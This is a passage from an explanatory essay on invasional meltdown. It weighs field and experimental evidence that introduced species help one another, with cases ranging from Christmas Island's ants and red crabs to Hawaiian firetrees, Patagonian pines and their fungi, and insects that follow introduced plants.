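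Most of the island's 22 introduced land snails are much smaller, and they entered the forest without the ants' help. O'Loughlin and Green's 2015 survey covered 28 sites in intact forest, supercolonies, ghosted forest and forest that crabs had recolonised after baiting. Introduced snails lived alongside crabs in intact forest, but they were more abundant where the crabs had gone, as were four native species. The snail community in recovered forest did not differ from that in intact forest. O'Loughlin and Green class the increase as population release because the snails were already living in intact forest.

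Crabs could hold down a snail population by eating the snails or by eating the leaf litter the snails live in. *Habitat augmentation drives secondary invasion* (O'Loughlin and Green, 2016) describes an experiment that separated the two effects. The researchers worked at one site with abundant crabs and one ghosted site. At each site they marked out ten blocks of four plots, each plot two metres square, with one plot for each combination of many or few crabs and much or little litter. Fences kept crabs out of plots at the site with abundant crabs, and kept three adult crabs in each fenced plot at the ghosted site. Wire roofs caught falling leaves above the plots meant to have neither crabs nor litter, and the researchers kept adding leaves to the plots meant to have both.

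Snail numbers depended on the amount of litter at both sites. After five months in the intact forest, plots with plenty of litter, whether or not crabs could enter, held about four times as many snails as the untouched plots. In the ghosted forest, plots with little litter held about a quarter as many snails as the untouched plots, with or without crabs.

Most of these snails were less than two millimetres long, and the crabs seem to overlook animals that small. When O'Loughlin and Green offered the crabs tethered snails of seven species, the crabs took more than half the snails of the four largest species and none of the two smallest.

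Neither site contained giant African land snails, so the experiment could not show whether extra litter helped that species. Ricciardi and Simberloff say it did, but the direct evidence supports the absence of predators as the explanation. The juvenile giant snails were the largest animals in the tethering test, and the crabs readily took them. It seems that the giant snail got into the forest because nothing there was eating it, while the tiny snails multiplied because they had more litter to live in and eat.

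Of the 17 snail species O'Loughlin and Green collected, 13 were introduced, but a single species of uncertain origin made up at least 60% of the 47,625 snails. They may therefore overstate the case when they call the increase in small snails a secondary invasion by a whole community.

### Did invasions speed up?

Ricciardi and Simberloff call Christmas Island an excellent documented example of a meltdown that has accelerated the accumulation of invaders and their impacts. The case clearly supports the weaker claims that invaders can help each other and can make a secondary invasion possible. These studies don't establish acceleration, because none of them compared the rate at which new species established before and after the supercolonies formed. The giant snail was already on the island and the small snails were already in the forest, so none of them added to the island's list of introduced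 species.

In 2003, O'Dowd and colleagues predicted that secondary invasions would speed up, because crabs had been eating snails and the seedlings of some introduced plants. The giant snail's spread supported this prediction, but it is a single case.

The impacts accumulated quickly, but the giant African land snail seems to have added little to them. Researchers who had expected it to reduce leaf litter and seedling survival on the island reported in The Conversation's *Who's afraid of the giant African land snail* that their evidence did not support this. Nearly all the known damage comes from the ants and the scale insects.

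It is harder to tell whether the ants and scale insects have a synergistic impact than the 2003 paper implies. O'Dowd and colleagues used the word "synergism", but they only compared forest where both insects were abundant with forest where both were scarce. They had no sites with many ants and few scale insects, or the reverse. Such sites may be rare if ants can't stay abundant without honeydew. The decades before 1989 offer a rough substitute, because the ants were then present in small numbers and did no obvious harm. Synergy is therefore plausible, but nobody has measured how large it is.

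### Poison, a wasp and the return of the crabs

Australian authorities began testing hand-spread poison bait in 1999 and dropped bait from a helicopter in September 2002. The bait contains fipronil, a broad-spectrum insecticide. In the hand-baiting trials, less than half a gram of fipronil per hectare killed over 99% of the ants on the ground. Stork and colleagues detected little immediate harm to other canopy arthropods. They counted fewer imperial pigeons, a native species, in baited forest eight months later, but judged that the programme deserved support.

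Baiting can bring the crabs back. The recovered sites in the 2015 snail survey had gone six to nine years without bait, and their crabs were about as dense as those in intact forest. O'Loughlin and Green had picked those sites because crabs had recolonised them, so they show that recovery is possible, but not how often it happens. The ants also return from remote and inaccessible places within a few years, according to Parks Australia, which runs the national park. By 2015 managers had treated about 5,000 hectares, half of the island's rainforest.

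Scientists therefore went after the ants' food. *Tachardiaephagus somervillei* is a Malaysian wasp about two millimetres long that lays its eggs inside mature female lac scales, and its young kill them. Neumann, O'Dowd and Green (2018), in *Host specificity of an encyrtid parasitoid*, report that in field tests the wasp attacked none of eight other scale insect species. A risk analysis by Australia's Department of Agriculture and Water Resources (2015) recommended permitting the release, and scientists brought the wasp to the island in 2016. It was one more introduced species, this time brought in to break up a partnership between two others. (Removing an invader can also backfire, which a later section takes up.)

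The wasp's release is also a large but imperfect test of how much the ants need the lac scale. If the scale's honeydew sustains the supercolonies, they should shrink as the scale declines. The scale did decline, but the effect on supercolonies is not yet known, according to an undated Parks Australia page on the project. In early 2019, more than two years after the wasp's arrival, rangers noticed unusual numbers of dead crabs during the migration. Parks Australia (2020) reported that supercolonies had formed along most of the coast and that the wasp had not had time to take full effect. Staff spent six months baiting the supercolonies from helicopters and by hand.

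In October 2025 Brendon Tiernan, who coordinates the park's field work on threatened species, told The Guardian (2025) that the wasp had done a "fantastic job" of suppressing the lac scale, but that the ants were tapping other food sources and "we haven't won the war". The soft scales may well be among those sources. The ants may need honeydew, but not from any particular species. The wasp's narrow diet makes it safe to release, but also means that it doesn't attack the ants' other partners.

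There are certainly more crabs now, but it is hard to say how many more. Tuoi Tre News' *Red crabs begin annual march to sea on Australia's Christmas Island* (2026), an AFP report from November, says their number rose from around 50 million to more than 100 million. A year earlier, Tiernan had suggested there might be over 180 million. Both figures could be right if the lower one covers only the crabs that migrate. Young crabs stay in the forest for four to five years before joining the migration, according to The New Daily's *Christmas Island delighted to be overrun by massive red crab invasion* (2022).

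The original number of crabs is less certain. The Guardian reports an estimate that about two-thirds of the crabs were lost between the early 2000s and the mid-2010s. If the remaining third was 50 million, there were once about 150 million. But the losses that O'Dowd and colleagues reported in 2003 imply only 40 to 45 million crabs before the ants began killing them.

Small differences in density could account for much of this. The island has about 100 square kilometres of rainforest, so half a crab per square metre makes 50 million and one per square metre makes 100 million. The intact sites in the 2015 snail survey had about half a crab per square metre, and the uninvaded sites in the 2003 study had 1.2 burrows per square metre. Christmas Island National Park's *The 2007 Island Wide Survey Report* describes surveys of ants and crabs every two years from 2001, on a grid that began with 980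 points. Densities from those points over time would be much more informative than the totals in the news.

Baiting was probably the main cause of the recovery. It kills ants within weeks, and crabs had recolonised some baited forest years before anyone released the wasp. The wasp has probably helped by cutting the ants' food supply, but rangers kept baiting after its release, so the two effects are hard to separate. Parks Australia (2024) reported drone baiting of 76 hectares of supercolonies in August 2024, after more than 56 hectares the year before. These areas are much smaller than the 2,500 hectares infested in 2001. The difference might be due to the wasp, the heavy baiting of 2019, or limits on how much ground a drone can cover.

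Conditions at sea also contributed greatly to the increase. Female crabs release their eggs into the ocean, where currents and predators determine how many young return. Tiernan said it was unclear why so many had come back in the bumper years. One large return came in February 2020, just after the emergency baiting. Those crabs would have been old enough to migrate from about 2024, so they may account for part of the recent increase. Baiting also helped by letting more adults reach the coast alive, but it can't explain why so many young survived at sea.

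## Invaders that change the habitat or remove the natives that kept others out

On Christmas Island, the ants opened the forest to the giant land snail by killing the crabs that ate it. Ricciardi and Simberloff note that indirect effects like this play a major role in the few cases where a meltdown seems to have changed a whole ecosystem. An invader can help others indirectly in two main ways. It can act as an ecosystem engineer, changing the soil, the water or how often a place burns, or it can remove a native species that was holding other invaders back.

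O'Loughlin and Green divide this kind of help into three links: the first invader weakens something, that thing had been holding back the second invader, and the second invader does better as a result. They note that researchers rarely study all three links together. Many pairs of invaders may instead both thrive because people have cleared land, dug ponds or built harbours, without either species helping the other.

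### A tree that adds nitrogen to volcanic ash

The firetree, *Morella faya* (*Myrica faya* in older papers), is a small evergreen from the Azores, Madeira and the Canary Islands. Portuguese immigrants took it to Hawaii in the late 1800s. Foresters planted it widely in the 1920s and 1930s but stopped when they saw how easily it took over pastures. It turned up in otherwise undisturbed parts of Hawaii Volcanoes National Park in 1961. Park staff removed 92,000 firetrees between 1973 and 1977, then gave up in all but a few small areas. By 1985 the tree had spread over 12,200 hectares of the park.

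Fresh lava and ash contain most of the minerals that plants need, but hardly any nitrogen in a form they can use. Air is mostly nitrogen gas, but plants can't use it directly. *Frankia* bacteria, which live in small swellings called nodules on the firetree's roots, convert the gas into a form the tree can use, and the tree supplies them with sugars. Two native trees of the pea family also have bacteria that do this and grow within five kilometres of the young volcanic sites, but they have large seeds that birds don't spread, and they haven't colonised the sites.

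Vitousek and Walker (1989), in *Biological Invasion by Myrica Faya in Hawai'i*, measured how much nitrogen the firetree adds. Their main sites were near the summit of Kilauea, where an eruption in 1959 had dropped one to two metres of cinder on an old forest and thinned it without killing it. They sealed freshly dug nodules in vials with acetylene. The enzyme that converts nitrogen gas also turns acetylene into ethylene, which is easy to measure. A gram of nodule produced 11.6 micromoles of ethylene an hour on average, and three molecules of ethylene correspond to one of nitrogen gas. The most heavily invaded site had about 39,200 grams of nodules per hectare. If the nodules work 12 hours a day all year, the yearly total per hectare is

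39,200 × 11.6 × 12 × 365 ÷ 3 ≈ 664 million micromoles of nitrogen gas

which weighs just over 18.5 kilograms. Vitousek and Walker estimated the other sources of nitrogen as well.

| Nitrogen added (kg per hectare per year) | Heavily invaded site | Recently invaded site |
|---|---|---|
| Firetree | 18.5 | 0.2 |
| Lichens, leaf litter and rotting wood | 0.2 | 0.25 |
| Rain | 3.8 | 3.8 |

The firetree figure is an extrapolation from nodules in small vials, and the nodules were more active in summer than the calculation assumes for the rest of the year. But even if the figure were twice the true value, the firetree would still add more nitrogen than all the other sources combined.

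Extra nitrogen matters only if plants were short of it and can take it up. Vitousek and Walker fertilised 30 ʻōhiʻa trees, the dominant native species, and their trunks thickened by 0.33 centimetres a year, compared with 0.09 for 30 unfertilised trees. Fallen firetree leaves also released their nitrogen much sooner than ʻōhiʻa leaves did, within 6 to 12 months if they lay under a firetree.

To find out which plants might benefit from firetree soil, the researchers grew seedlings for a year in soil from under firetrees and from under the native ʻōhiʻa. Strawberry guava, an introduced tree that invades Hawaiian rainforest, reached 1.12 grams in firetree soil and 0.58 grams in ʻōhiʻa soil. ʻŌhiʻa seedlings reached 0.99 grams in firetree soil and 0.73 grams in their own, a difference that could be due to chance, so the native tree may have gained too, though less than the invader. The experiment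 did not include the shade under a firetree, whose crown cuts the light by roughly 96%. At that light level, even firetree seedlings barely grew. A native seedling under a firetree may therefore lose more from the shade than it gains from the nitrogen.

The firetree also benefited introduced animals. Ricciardi and Simberloff report that its nitrogen-rich leaf litter made introduced earthworms more abundant, and that an introduced leafhopper, a plant-eating insect, became more numerous near the trees. When firetrees die, the nitrogen they leave in the soil may help other introduced plants.

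This is good evidence that one invader helped another, but weaker evidence of secondary invasion. Strawberry guava was already invading Hawaiian rainforests, so it didn't need the firetree to get established. O'Loughlin and Green write that the extra nitrogen promotes plants that had been held back. In 1989, Vitousek and Walker could only predict that the nitrogen would eventually let in a wider range of introduced species. They based this mainly on the fact that fertile soils in Hawaii already had more of them.

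Human disturbance doesn't explain the firetree case well. People brought the tree to Hawaii and planted it in large numbers, which gave it a head start. But an eruption had opened up the forest at the main study sites, and human disturbance wouldn't account for the extra nitrogen under the firetrees.

Other species helped the firetree spread. The Japanese white-eye, an introduced bird, made more than 85% of the recorded bird visits to the trees, and 36% of the 46 white-eyes that researchers caught had firetree seeds in their droppings. Vitousek and Walker were unsure whether the tree could have invaded with only the remaining native birds to carry its seeds. The native ʻōhiʻa tree also helped. Birds usually perched in ʻōhiʻa and dropped the seeds below, where they sprouted better than in the open. On soil cleared of leaf litter under ʻōhiʻa, 4 to 5% of viable seeds sprouted, compared with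 about 0.1% or less in the open.

### Grass, fire and the firetree's second opening

Lower down Kilauea, in drier woodland, introduced grasses changed how often the land burned. In the 1960s and 1970s two introduced bunchgrasses, beardgrass and broomsedge, filled the gaps between the shrubs that made up most of the native understorey. Dry grass carries fire from shrub to shrub, and the fire kills most of the native woody plants. The grass grows back before they do, which leaves more fuel for the next fire.

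Large fires burned the woodland in 1970 and 1987, and afterwards the African grass *Melinis minutiflora* formed a dense mat that kept native seedlings from coming up. According to *Ecosystem vs. community recovery 25 years after grass invasions and fire* (D'Antonio, Yelenik and Mack, 2017), the bunchgrasses had changed the fuel first. *Melinis*, which is usually blamed for the fires, may well have fuelled the second one, but it probably also benefited from the bunchgrasses.

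In the 1990s, soil microbes under the introduced grasses were releasing usable nitrogen two to four times as fast as before the invasion. Ecologists at the time had good reason to think that the extra nitrogen would make such an invasion self-sustaining.

Yelenik and D'Antonio (2013), in *Self-reinforcing impacts of plant invasions change over time*, went back and found that over 17 years the release of nitrogen had dropped to its level before the invasion. The grasses were dying back, and according to *Plant Invasions*, UC Santa Barbara's account of the work, they covered less ground than before. Yelenik and D'Antonio also planted seedlings in plots where they varied the nitrogen and the competition from grass. Less nitrogen didn't bring the native plants back. The firetree gained most, which makes sense because it doesn't have to get its nitrogen from the soil.

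For their 2017 study of what had grown in the meantime, D'Antonio and her colleagues compared five burned sites with five nearby sites that had never burned, all on what had once been continuous woodland. They measured every woody plant in 21 plots, each ten metres square, and remeasured marked stems a year later. At the burned sites, the firetree's share of the year's new above-ground plant growth had risen from zero in the mid-1990s to 63% in 2011–12. The researchers had measured grass differently in the 1990s, so the comparison is rough, but the change is much too large for that to explain it.

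Total growth at the burned sites, once about 65% lower than in the unburned woodland, had caught up, but most native plants hadn't recovered. Native shrubs produced 20 times as much new growth in the unburned woodland as at the burned sites. One native shrub, ʻaʻaliʻi, did come back after the fires and is common among the grass.

The firetree didn't depend on the fires or on *Melinis*. It grew at about the same density in the unburned woodland, where its share of new growth rose from nothing to 21%. The fires did seem to help it, since its stems thickened by about 17% a year at the burned sites and 12% in the woodland, probably because it had fewer native competitors where the fires had been. But firetree seedlings do badly in thick *Melinis*, and no trees established themselves in the first ten years after the last fire. The firetree therefore increased later at least partly because the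 grass was weakening.

Ricciardi and Simberloff offer this history as a possible punctuated meltdown, one that stops and starts again. The feedback that favoured the grass did stop, and there is some evidence that facilitation among invaders then restarted. D'Antonio and colleagues report that established firetrees enrich the grass for several metres beyond their crowns. But this thickens the grass, which keeps out young firetrees, so they expect the two invaders to persist together as an open savanna. There is no sign so far that this is speeding up invasions by other species.

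Land clearance doesn't explain the difference between the burned and unburned sites, because they all lie on the same lava flows inside a national park. But all the burned sites burned in the same two fires, so the five sites are not five independent tests. Another fire in another year might have led to a different result.

*Climate Change Forces New Understanding of Plant Invasions in Hawai`i Ecosystems* (Environment Hawai'i, 2014) reports a talk in which D'Antonio called pictures of landscapes full of invaders "snapshots". Her own sites support the implied warning that such pictures can mislead. A study there that ended in the mid-1990s would have found a self-sustaining grassland and no firetrees.

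### Beavers, muskrats and mink

Beavers are the best-known animal engineers. People brought North American beavers, muskrats and mink separately to the southern tip of South America. A beaver dam floods the forest along a stream and turns it into ponds and wet meadows, where grasses and rushes grow.

In 2016 the ecologist Ramiro Crego and his colleagues reported on all three animals on Navarino Island, in southern Chile. They found muskrats more often in waters that beavers had altered than in free-flowing streams. Inland, muskrats made up more than half of the mink's food by weight, while mink on the coast ate mostly fish. The researchers proposed that beavers make habitat for muskrats, and that muskrats then support mink where they would otherwise have less to eat.

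This is plausible, but the evidence for each step is observational. Muskrats like still or slow water with plants along the edge, and they may simply choose the same valleys as beavers do. Removing beavers and their dams from some streams but not others would show whether beavers help muskrats. The diet study shows that mink eat muskrats, but not how many mink there would be without them. The coastal mink also suggest that the species could have colonised the island without muskrats, so muskrats probably help it spread inland but aren't essential to the invasion.

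The last link matters most for native animals, because mink kill native birds and small rodents. Ricciardi and Simberloff say that the three mammals together have strongly affected both groups. If the proposed chain is right, a beaver dam can lead to the loss of a bird's nest through its effects on two other species. People are responsible for the presence of all three animals, but human land clearance probably doesn't explain the ponds, because beavers make them.

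Beavers may help other invaders too. *Introduced beaver improve growth of non‐native trout in Tierra del Fuego* found a benefit to introduced fish. But faster growth of individual trout doesn't necessarily mean more trout. Gurevitch raised the same kind of objection to many of the early examples of facilitation.

### Sunfish, dragonflies and bullfrogs

An invader can also help another by removing the natives that kept it out, without changing the soil or water. Bluegill sunfish, for example, protect bullfrog tadpoles by eating the dragonfly nymphs that prey on them. The bluegill mostly leave the tadpoles alone because they taste bad. Both species come from eastern North America, where they have long lived in the same waters.

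Michael Adams, Christopher Pearl and Bruce Bury tested this in a replicated field experiment in Oregon, published in 2003. No bullfrog tadpoles survived where native dragonfly nymphs were present without sunfish. Where sunfish were also present, they reduced the number of nymphs, and some tadpoles survived. The experiment covers all three of O'Loughlin and Green's links, because the fish reduced the nymphs, the nymphs killed the tadpoles, and the tadpoles did better with the fish.

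The zero survival shows complete dependence only under the conditions of the experiment. A real pond may have fewer nymphs, or more places for tadpoles to hide. The researchers also surveyed ponds, and found that the best predictors of how many bullfrogs lived there were the presence of introduced fish and the shape of the pond bottom. The fish may therefore affect which Oregon ponds fill up with bullfrogs, but the survey leaves open whether bullfrogs could have colonised the region without them.

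Human activity could explain part of the pattern in the survey. People dig permanent ponds and stock them with fish, and bullfrogs need permanent water because their tadpoles often take more than a year to develop. The two species would then turn up together even if the fish did nothing for the frogs. This can't explain the experiment's results, because the researchers chose where to put the sunfish.

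Native frogs probably gain much less than bullfrogs do from the loss of dragonfly nymphs, because sunfish eat the tadpoles of many western species, which lack the bullfrog's bad taste. The fish can therefore help an introduced frog and harm native ones in the same pond.

### A clam that stayed scarce for decades

The eastern gem clam came to California from the Atlantic coast in the late 1800s, in shipments of oysters. It reached Bodega Harbor, north of San Francisco, by about 1960 and stayed scarce there for over thirty years. Two small native clams of the genus *Nutricola* were far more common. Then the European green crab arrived, and from about 1994 the gem clam spread quickly through the harbor.

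The ecologist Edwin Grosholz, who published the case in 2005, had records of both kinds of clam from several places in the harbour. His university, UC Davis, reports his estimate that the native clams fell from about 10,000 per square yard to fewer than 1,000. The gem clam increased about a hundredfold, according to the *Species Regional Summary* in NEMESIS, a database of introduced marine species.

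Timing alone couldn't show that the crab was responsible, so Grosholz tested each step separately. In the laboratory, green crabs preferred native clams to gem clams by two to one, apparently because the native clams are larger. He then tested whether native clams had been limiting the gem clams.

He kept gem clams at different densities, with and without native clams, and measured how much they grew. At densities like those after the crab arrived, with 10 or 20 clams of each kind together, the native clams had no detectable effect. At densities like those before the crab arrived, he compared groups of 40 gem clams, 80 gem clams, and 40 gem clams with 40 native clams. The last two groups were equally crowded. Science News' *Bivalve Takeover* reports that gem clams grew only half as fast in crowds of native clams as in dense colonies of their own kind. So crowding alone wasn't the cause, and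 the native clams were stronger competitors than other gem clams were.

A clam that grows slowly probably produces fewer young and stays vulnerable for longer, but the experiments didn't follow a population over generations. The evidence for an effect on the population comes from records of one harbour and one arrival of crabs. Even so, the crab's preference, the competition experiment and the timing all fit with indirect help, and this is one of the better-supported cases of it.

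O'Loughlin and Green use this clam as an example of population release. The clam may have needed the crab, or something else that killed native clams, to become abundant in the harbour.

NEMESIS also records increases in two kinds of marine worm and a small crustacean, probably because the native clams had declined. The green crab seems to have helped several of the clams' neighbours, whether or not they were invaders. But a native shore crab became much scarcer within a few years of the green crab's arrival.

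Human disturbance is a weak explanation for the gem clam's spread. Oyster shipments brought the clam to California, but it stayed uncommon in a working harbour for decades. A change in how people used the harbour in the mid-1990s could have favoured it, but wouldn't explain why native clams slowed its growth in the experiments.

An introduced crab may have had a similar effect in the Baltic Sea. *Novel crab predator causes marine ecosystem regime shift* reports that the crab breaks open clams and snails within seconds. After it arrived, the biomass of the zebra mussel, also introduced, doubled. The study suggests that the crab left more microscopic algae in the water by reducing the bivalves that had been filtering them out.

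An invader can also help another invader by poisoning the native animals that eat it. In Australia, yellow-spotted monitor lizards die after eating poisonous cane toads, which people introduced. Ricciardi and Simberloff report that feral cats then became more abundant, because the lizards had competed with the cats and preyed on them. The cats were already widespread in Australia, so they didn't depend on the toads to invade.

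Both happened off Nova Scotia and New England. In the 1990s a European bryozoan, a tiny animal that lives in crusty colonies, spread over the native kelp and made it brittle, so storms tore it away. More light then reached the seabed, and the introduced seaweed *Codium fragile* grew there. A disease also killed many of the sea urchins that would have grazed on the *Codium*. But warmer water had allowed the bryozoan to multiply, so invaders helping one another can only partly explain the loss of the kelp.

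## Plants that cannot invade until their partners arrive

When people carry a plant across an ocean, it often leaves behind species it relied on at home. Most plants take up nutrients with the help of root fungi. Legumes such as clover get nitrogen from bacteria called rhizobia, which live in nodules on their roots, as *Frankia* bacteria do on firetree roots. Many plants produce little or no seed unless an animal brings them pollen, and some hardly spread unless an animal carries their seeds. An introduced plant may therefore stay for decades where people planted it, then begin to invade when another introduced species arrives and does what the missing partner did.

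Ecologists call a partnership obligate if a species can't survive or reproduce without it, and facultative if the species only does better with it. A plant with an obligate partnership can still invade if a local species can fill the partner's role. For example, a plant that needs insects to pollinate its flowers can reproduce abroad if any kind of bee will do. But a plant can't invade if it needs one particular partner, or one of a few, and the new place has none of them.

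Many introduced plants can rely on native partners. Aslan, Sikes and Gedan (2015) write in *Research on mutualisms between native and non-native partners* that such new partnerships are increasing around the world as introductions speed up. Help from an introduced partner also may not matter much. O'Loughlin and Green mention introduced honeybees that increased an introduced plant's seed set, and introduced bison that spread the seeds of others, but Gurevitch's objection implies that more seeds don't necessarily lead to more plants.

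Bacterial partners can change quickly. Ricciardi and Simberloff describe introduced legumes that don't associate with native rhizobia but thrive where their own rhizobia have come with them. The introduced rhizobia can then exchange genes with native ones, and some of the hybrids can live in soils where the purely introduced strains can't. The legumes can then spread into those soils, partly because of genes from native bacteria.

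### Pines and their root fungi

Pines and their relatives, such as the Douglas fir, need ectomycorrhizal fungi. The fungi wrap around the tips of a tree's roots and send fine threads into the soil that bring the tree water and nutrients, especially nitrogen and phosphorus. The tree supplies the fungi with sugars. Policelli (2020) describes pines as obligate partners of these fungi, unable to invade without them.

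In the northern forests where pines are native, spores of suitable fungi are so common that seedlings probably seldom lack them. Only one pine species grows naturally south of the equator, and its range extends only slightly past it. Southern soils have their own ectomycorrhizal fungi, for example on the roots of southern beeches, but pines often can't form partnerships with them. Foresters overcame this by bringing in northern fungi, sometimes deliberately and sometimes by accident in soil and leaf litter.

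Isla Victoria is a 20-kilometre-long island in a national park in Argentine Patagonia. People introduced about 135 species of foreign trees there between 1910 and the late 1930s. Some have begun to colonise the native forest, but *Exotic Mammals Disperse Exotic Fungi That Promote Invasion by Exotic Trees* (Nuñez, Hayward and colleagues, 2013) reports that these species are still found only near the old plantations.

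Missing fungi are only one possible reason the pines have not spread farther. Most pine seeds land close to the parent tree, and animals eat many of those that travel farther. *Multiple hypotheses explain Pinaceae invasion on Isla Victoria, Argentina* concluded that both seed-eating and a lack of suitable fungi may be holding the trees back. The two effects are hard to tell apart because the areas near the plantations have both suitable fungi and few seed-eating rodents.

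Martin Nuñez, Thomas Horton and Daniel Simberloff published a test of the fungal explanation in 2009. They ran field and greenhouse experiments in which neither mice nor seed supply could affect the result, and used DNA to identify the fungi on the seedlings' roots. Seedlings established more often and grew faster near the plantations. *Rhizopogon*, a common partner of invading pines, had colonised many seedlings there but few farther away. The lack of fungi was therefore limiting the trees' spread, though the researchers call it only part of the explanation.

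Pine seeds travel on the wind, but *Rhizopogon* fruits underground, like a truffle, so the wind is unlikely to carry many of its spores. Mammals find the fruiting bodies by smell, eat them and pass the spores in their droppings. Nuñez and colleagues therefore collected fresh droppings from introduced deer and wild boar near the plantations. They sanded off the outer millimetre of each sample, in case spores had landed on the droppings, then ground up the rest and mixed a teaspoonful into each pot of sterilised soil. They planted Douglas fir or ponderosa pine in 160 of these pots, and in 40 more that contained sterilised droppings.

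After nine months, ectomycorrhizal fungi had colonised 28 of the 80 seedlings grown with boar droppings, 13 of the 80 grown with deer droppings, and none of those grown with sterilised droppings. All seven fungal species the researchers identified were foreign to the region, and about 70% of the identifications were *Rhizopogon*. Native mammals probably do little to spread the fungi near the plantations. In 900 trap-days there, the researchers caught one mouse, whereas the same methods caught about 27 a day in a forest on the mainland a kilometre away.

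The experiment shows that boar and deer carry live spores, but not how far, because the droppings all came from within 200 metres of a plantation. It also doesn't show that more pines have established as a result. Deer have been on the island about as long as the pines, yet the trees stayed near the plantations, so deer alone were evidently not enough. Boar arrived only in 1999. They can walk several kilometres a day, and *Rhizopogon* spores can survive in the ground for years, so Nuñez and colleagues expected boar to build up a supply of spores farther out, allowing pines to grow there. Mapping young pines every few years could test this.

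Later sampling in Patagonia found that a single fungal species, rather than a pine's full set of northern fungi, could be enough to start an invasion. The obstacle is therefore easier to overcome than the word "obligate" might suggest.

Felling the pines may not restore the old conditions. In a 2014 study, the ecologist Ian Dickie and his colleagues grew seedlings of several species in New Zealand soils where lodgepole pine had invaded, including places where people had since removed it, and in soils with no history of pine. The pine's presence made seedlings of Douglas fir, another introduced tree, more likely to form partnerships with root fungi. It made no such difference to lodgepole pine, whose seedlings found suitable fungi in every soil.

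The pines had also left more available nitrogen and phosphorus in the soil, so grasses grew better. In the field, introduced grasses and herbs moved in after people removed the pines. The extra light from felling could also explain that spread, but not the better growth in the experiment. The pines therefore helped some later invaders through their fungi and others through soil nutrients.

### A fig tree and its wasp

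The Florida fig, *Ficus microcarpa*, is a clearer case of obligate dependence, because it can't produce viable seeds without one species of wasp, *Eupristina verticillata*. A fig is a hollow structure lined with tiny flowers. A female wasp crawls in through a small opening, pollinates the flowers and lays her eggs in some of them. Her daughters fly off with pollen to find another fig of the same kind, the only kind they can breed in.

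People brought the tree to Florida before the wasp arrived. They could grow more from cuttings, but the tree couldn't spread by seed. Ricciardi and Simberloff report that its invasion followed the wasp's arrival. Gurevitch's objection has little force here, because the tree produced no seeds at all without the wasp, though seeds also need a way to reach new ground and a suitable place to sprout.

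This would pass O'Loughlin and Green's strict test for a secondary invasion, although the order is unusual. The planted trees came first and allowed the wasp to establish, and the wasp then allowed the tree to escape from cultivation. But the wasp does nothing for Florida's other introduced plants.

### An ant that plants the seeds

A plant may also benefit greatly from a partner it doesn't need. Greater celandine, a European herb, has invaded eastern North America, as has the European ant *Myrmica rubra*. Ants carry celandine seeds to their nests, eat the fatty morsel attached to each seed and discard the rest, which can still sprout.

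Prior, Robinson and colleagues (2014), in *Mutualism between co-introduced species facilitates invasion and alters plant community structure*, set up small experimental communities with *Myrmica*, a native ant (*Aphaenogaster rudis*), or no ants. Each community with ants had one or two colonies of a single species. They gave the ants seeds of four ant-dispersed plants (celandine and some natives). *Myrmica* dispersed seeds better than the native ant, both in this experiment and in separate field and laboratory trials. Celandine dominated in the communities with the introduced ant, and native plants dominated in those with the native ant.

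Prior and colleagues concluded that *Myrmica* favoured celandine because of the traits of the ants and plants, not because the two had evolved together. Ricciardi and Simberloff nevertheless cite the experiment as an example of "preferential facilitation" among coevolved species, which is hard to reconcile with that conclusion.

The experiment shows that changing the ant species can change which plants come up. It is weaker evidence about celandine's spread across a continent, which may depend more on gardeners or disturbed ground than on *Myrmica*. Other introduced ants may not have the same effect, since earlier studies often found them worse than native ants at dispersing seeds.

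### Plants first, insects later

Plants can also be the missing partner. An insect that eats only eucalyptus can't establish in a country without eucalyptus, however many times ships bring it. In *Global proliferation of nonnative plants is a major driver of insect invasions*, Bertelsmeier, Bonnamour and colleagues (2024) argue that introduced plants may be a precondition for many later insect invasions, especially by specialists. The plants feed plant-eating insects, which in turn feed introduced predators and parasites.

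The case for this dependence is strongest for insects with few alternative hosts. The European woodwasp, whose main or only hosts are pines, reached New Zealand by about 1900 and later spread to every southern region with pine plantations. Parasites can follow the insects in turn. An Australian insect that feeds on eucalyptus appeared in Portugal, and a wasp that parasitises it appeared there four years later. New Zealand has more than 110 species of introduced aphids, and at least 10 introduced parasites of aphids have followed.

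Less specialised insects probably don't need an introduced plant to establish. The spotted lanternfly, an Asian insect that has invaded North America, prefers the introduced tree of heaven but also feeds on grapevines and native black walnut. Perhaps it could have established without the tree of heaven, but in smaller numbers. Bertelsmeier and colleagues acknowledge that few studies have explicitly tested whether an insect needed an introduced plant to establish.

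*Plant diversity drives global patterns of insect invasions* compared 44 areas, from small islands to whole continents, and found that the number of plant species best predicted the number of introduced insects. But this was true of native plants as well as introduced ones, so places with many kinds of plants may simply offer insects more to live on.

Bonnamour, Blake and colleagues, in *Historical plant introductions predict current insect invasions*, added a test based on timing. They divided the world into eight regions and counted the plants and insects introduced between and within them. Plant introductions up to 1900 predicted today's insect introductions better than those up to 2010. The gap was 11.7 points on a standard measure for comparing statistical models, and statisticians usually take a gap above 10 to mean that the weaker model has essentially no support. Plant introductions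 also predicted insect introductions better than trade did.

If recent plant introductions have the same effect as older ones, many insects have yet to appear. Bonnamour and colleagues estimated this "invasion debt" from the relationship between insect introductions and the plants of 1900. They used it to predict how many insect introductions the plants of 2010 should produce, then subtracted those already recorded. This left 3,442 further introductions, which would add about 35% to the 9,952 already known. Each introduction is one insect species reaching one region, so a species can count more than once.

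That figure and the century-long lag both call for some caution, because insects are small and often overlooked. For one large group of plant-feeding insects in the United States, the median delay between establishment and discovery was about 80 years. So some of the insects counted in the "debt" are probably already present, particularly in Africa, South America and tropical Asia, where records are poor.

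The plants' effect is also hard to separate from colonisation pressure. *Insect and plant invasions follow two waves of globalisation* found that the rates of the two kinds of invasion rose and fell together, with a correlation of 0.81. Imported plants often carry insects, and the plant trade accounts for nearly 90% of introductions of invertebrate plant pests to Great Britain. A count of introduced plants may therefore partly measure how many insects people shipped. Plants still mattered when Bonnamour and colleagues included general trade and trade in plant products in some of their models, but the value of a cargo is a poor guide to how many live insects it carried.

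Border inspections provide some of the missing information about failed invasions. Inspectors find far more insect species than ever establish, so arrival alone is often not enough. A lack of suitable plants is a good explanation for why many specialists fail, though cold weather or too few arrivals could also stop them.

This help also tends to go one way. Introduced trees often do well at first because the insects that feed on them did not come with them, and they lose that advantage as the insects arrive. Eucalyptus plantations outside Australia once had few pests, but the pests' rate of spread has increased nearly fivefold since the 1980s. The trees help these insects and are harmed by them. The number of introduced species grows, as the meltdown hypothesis predicts, but one of the earlier invaders does worse.

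### Does a shared past make species better partners?

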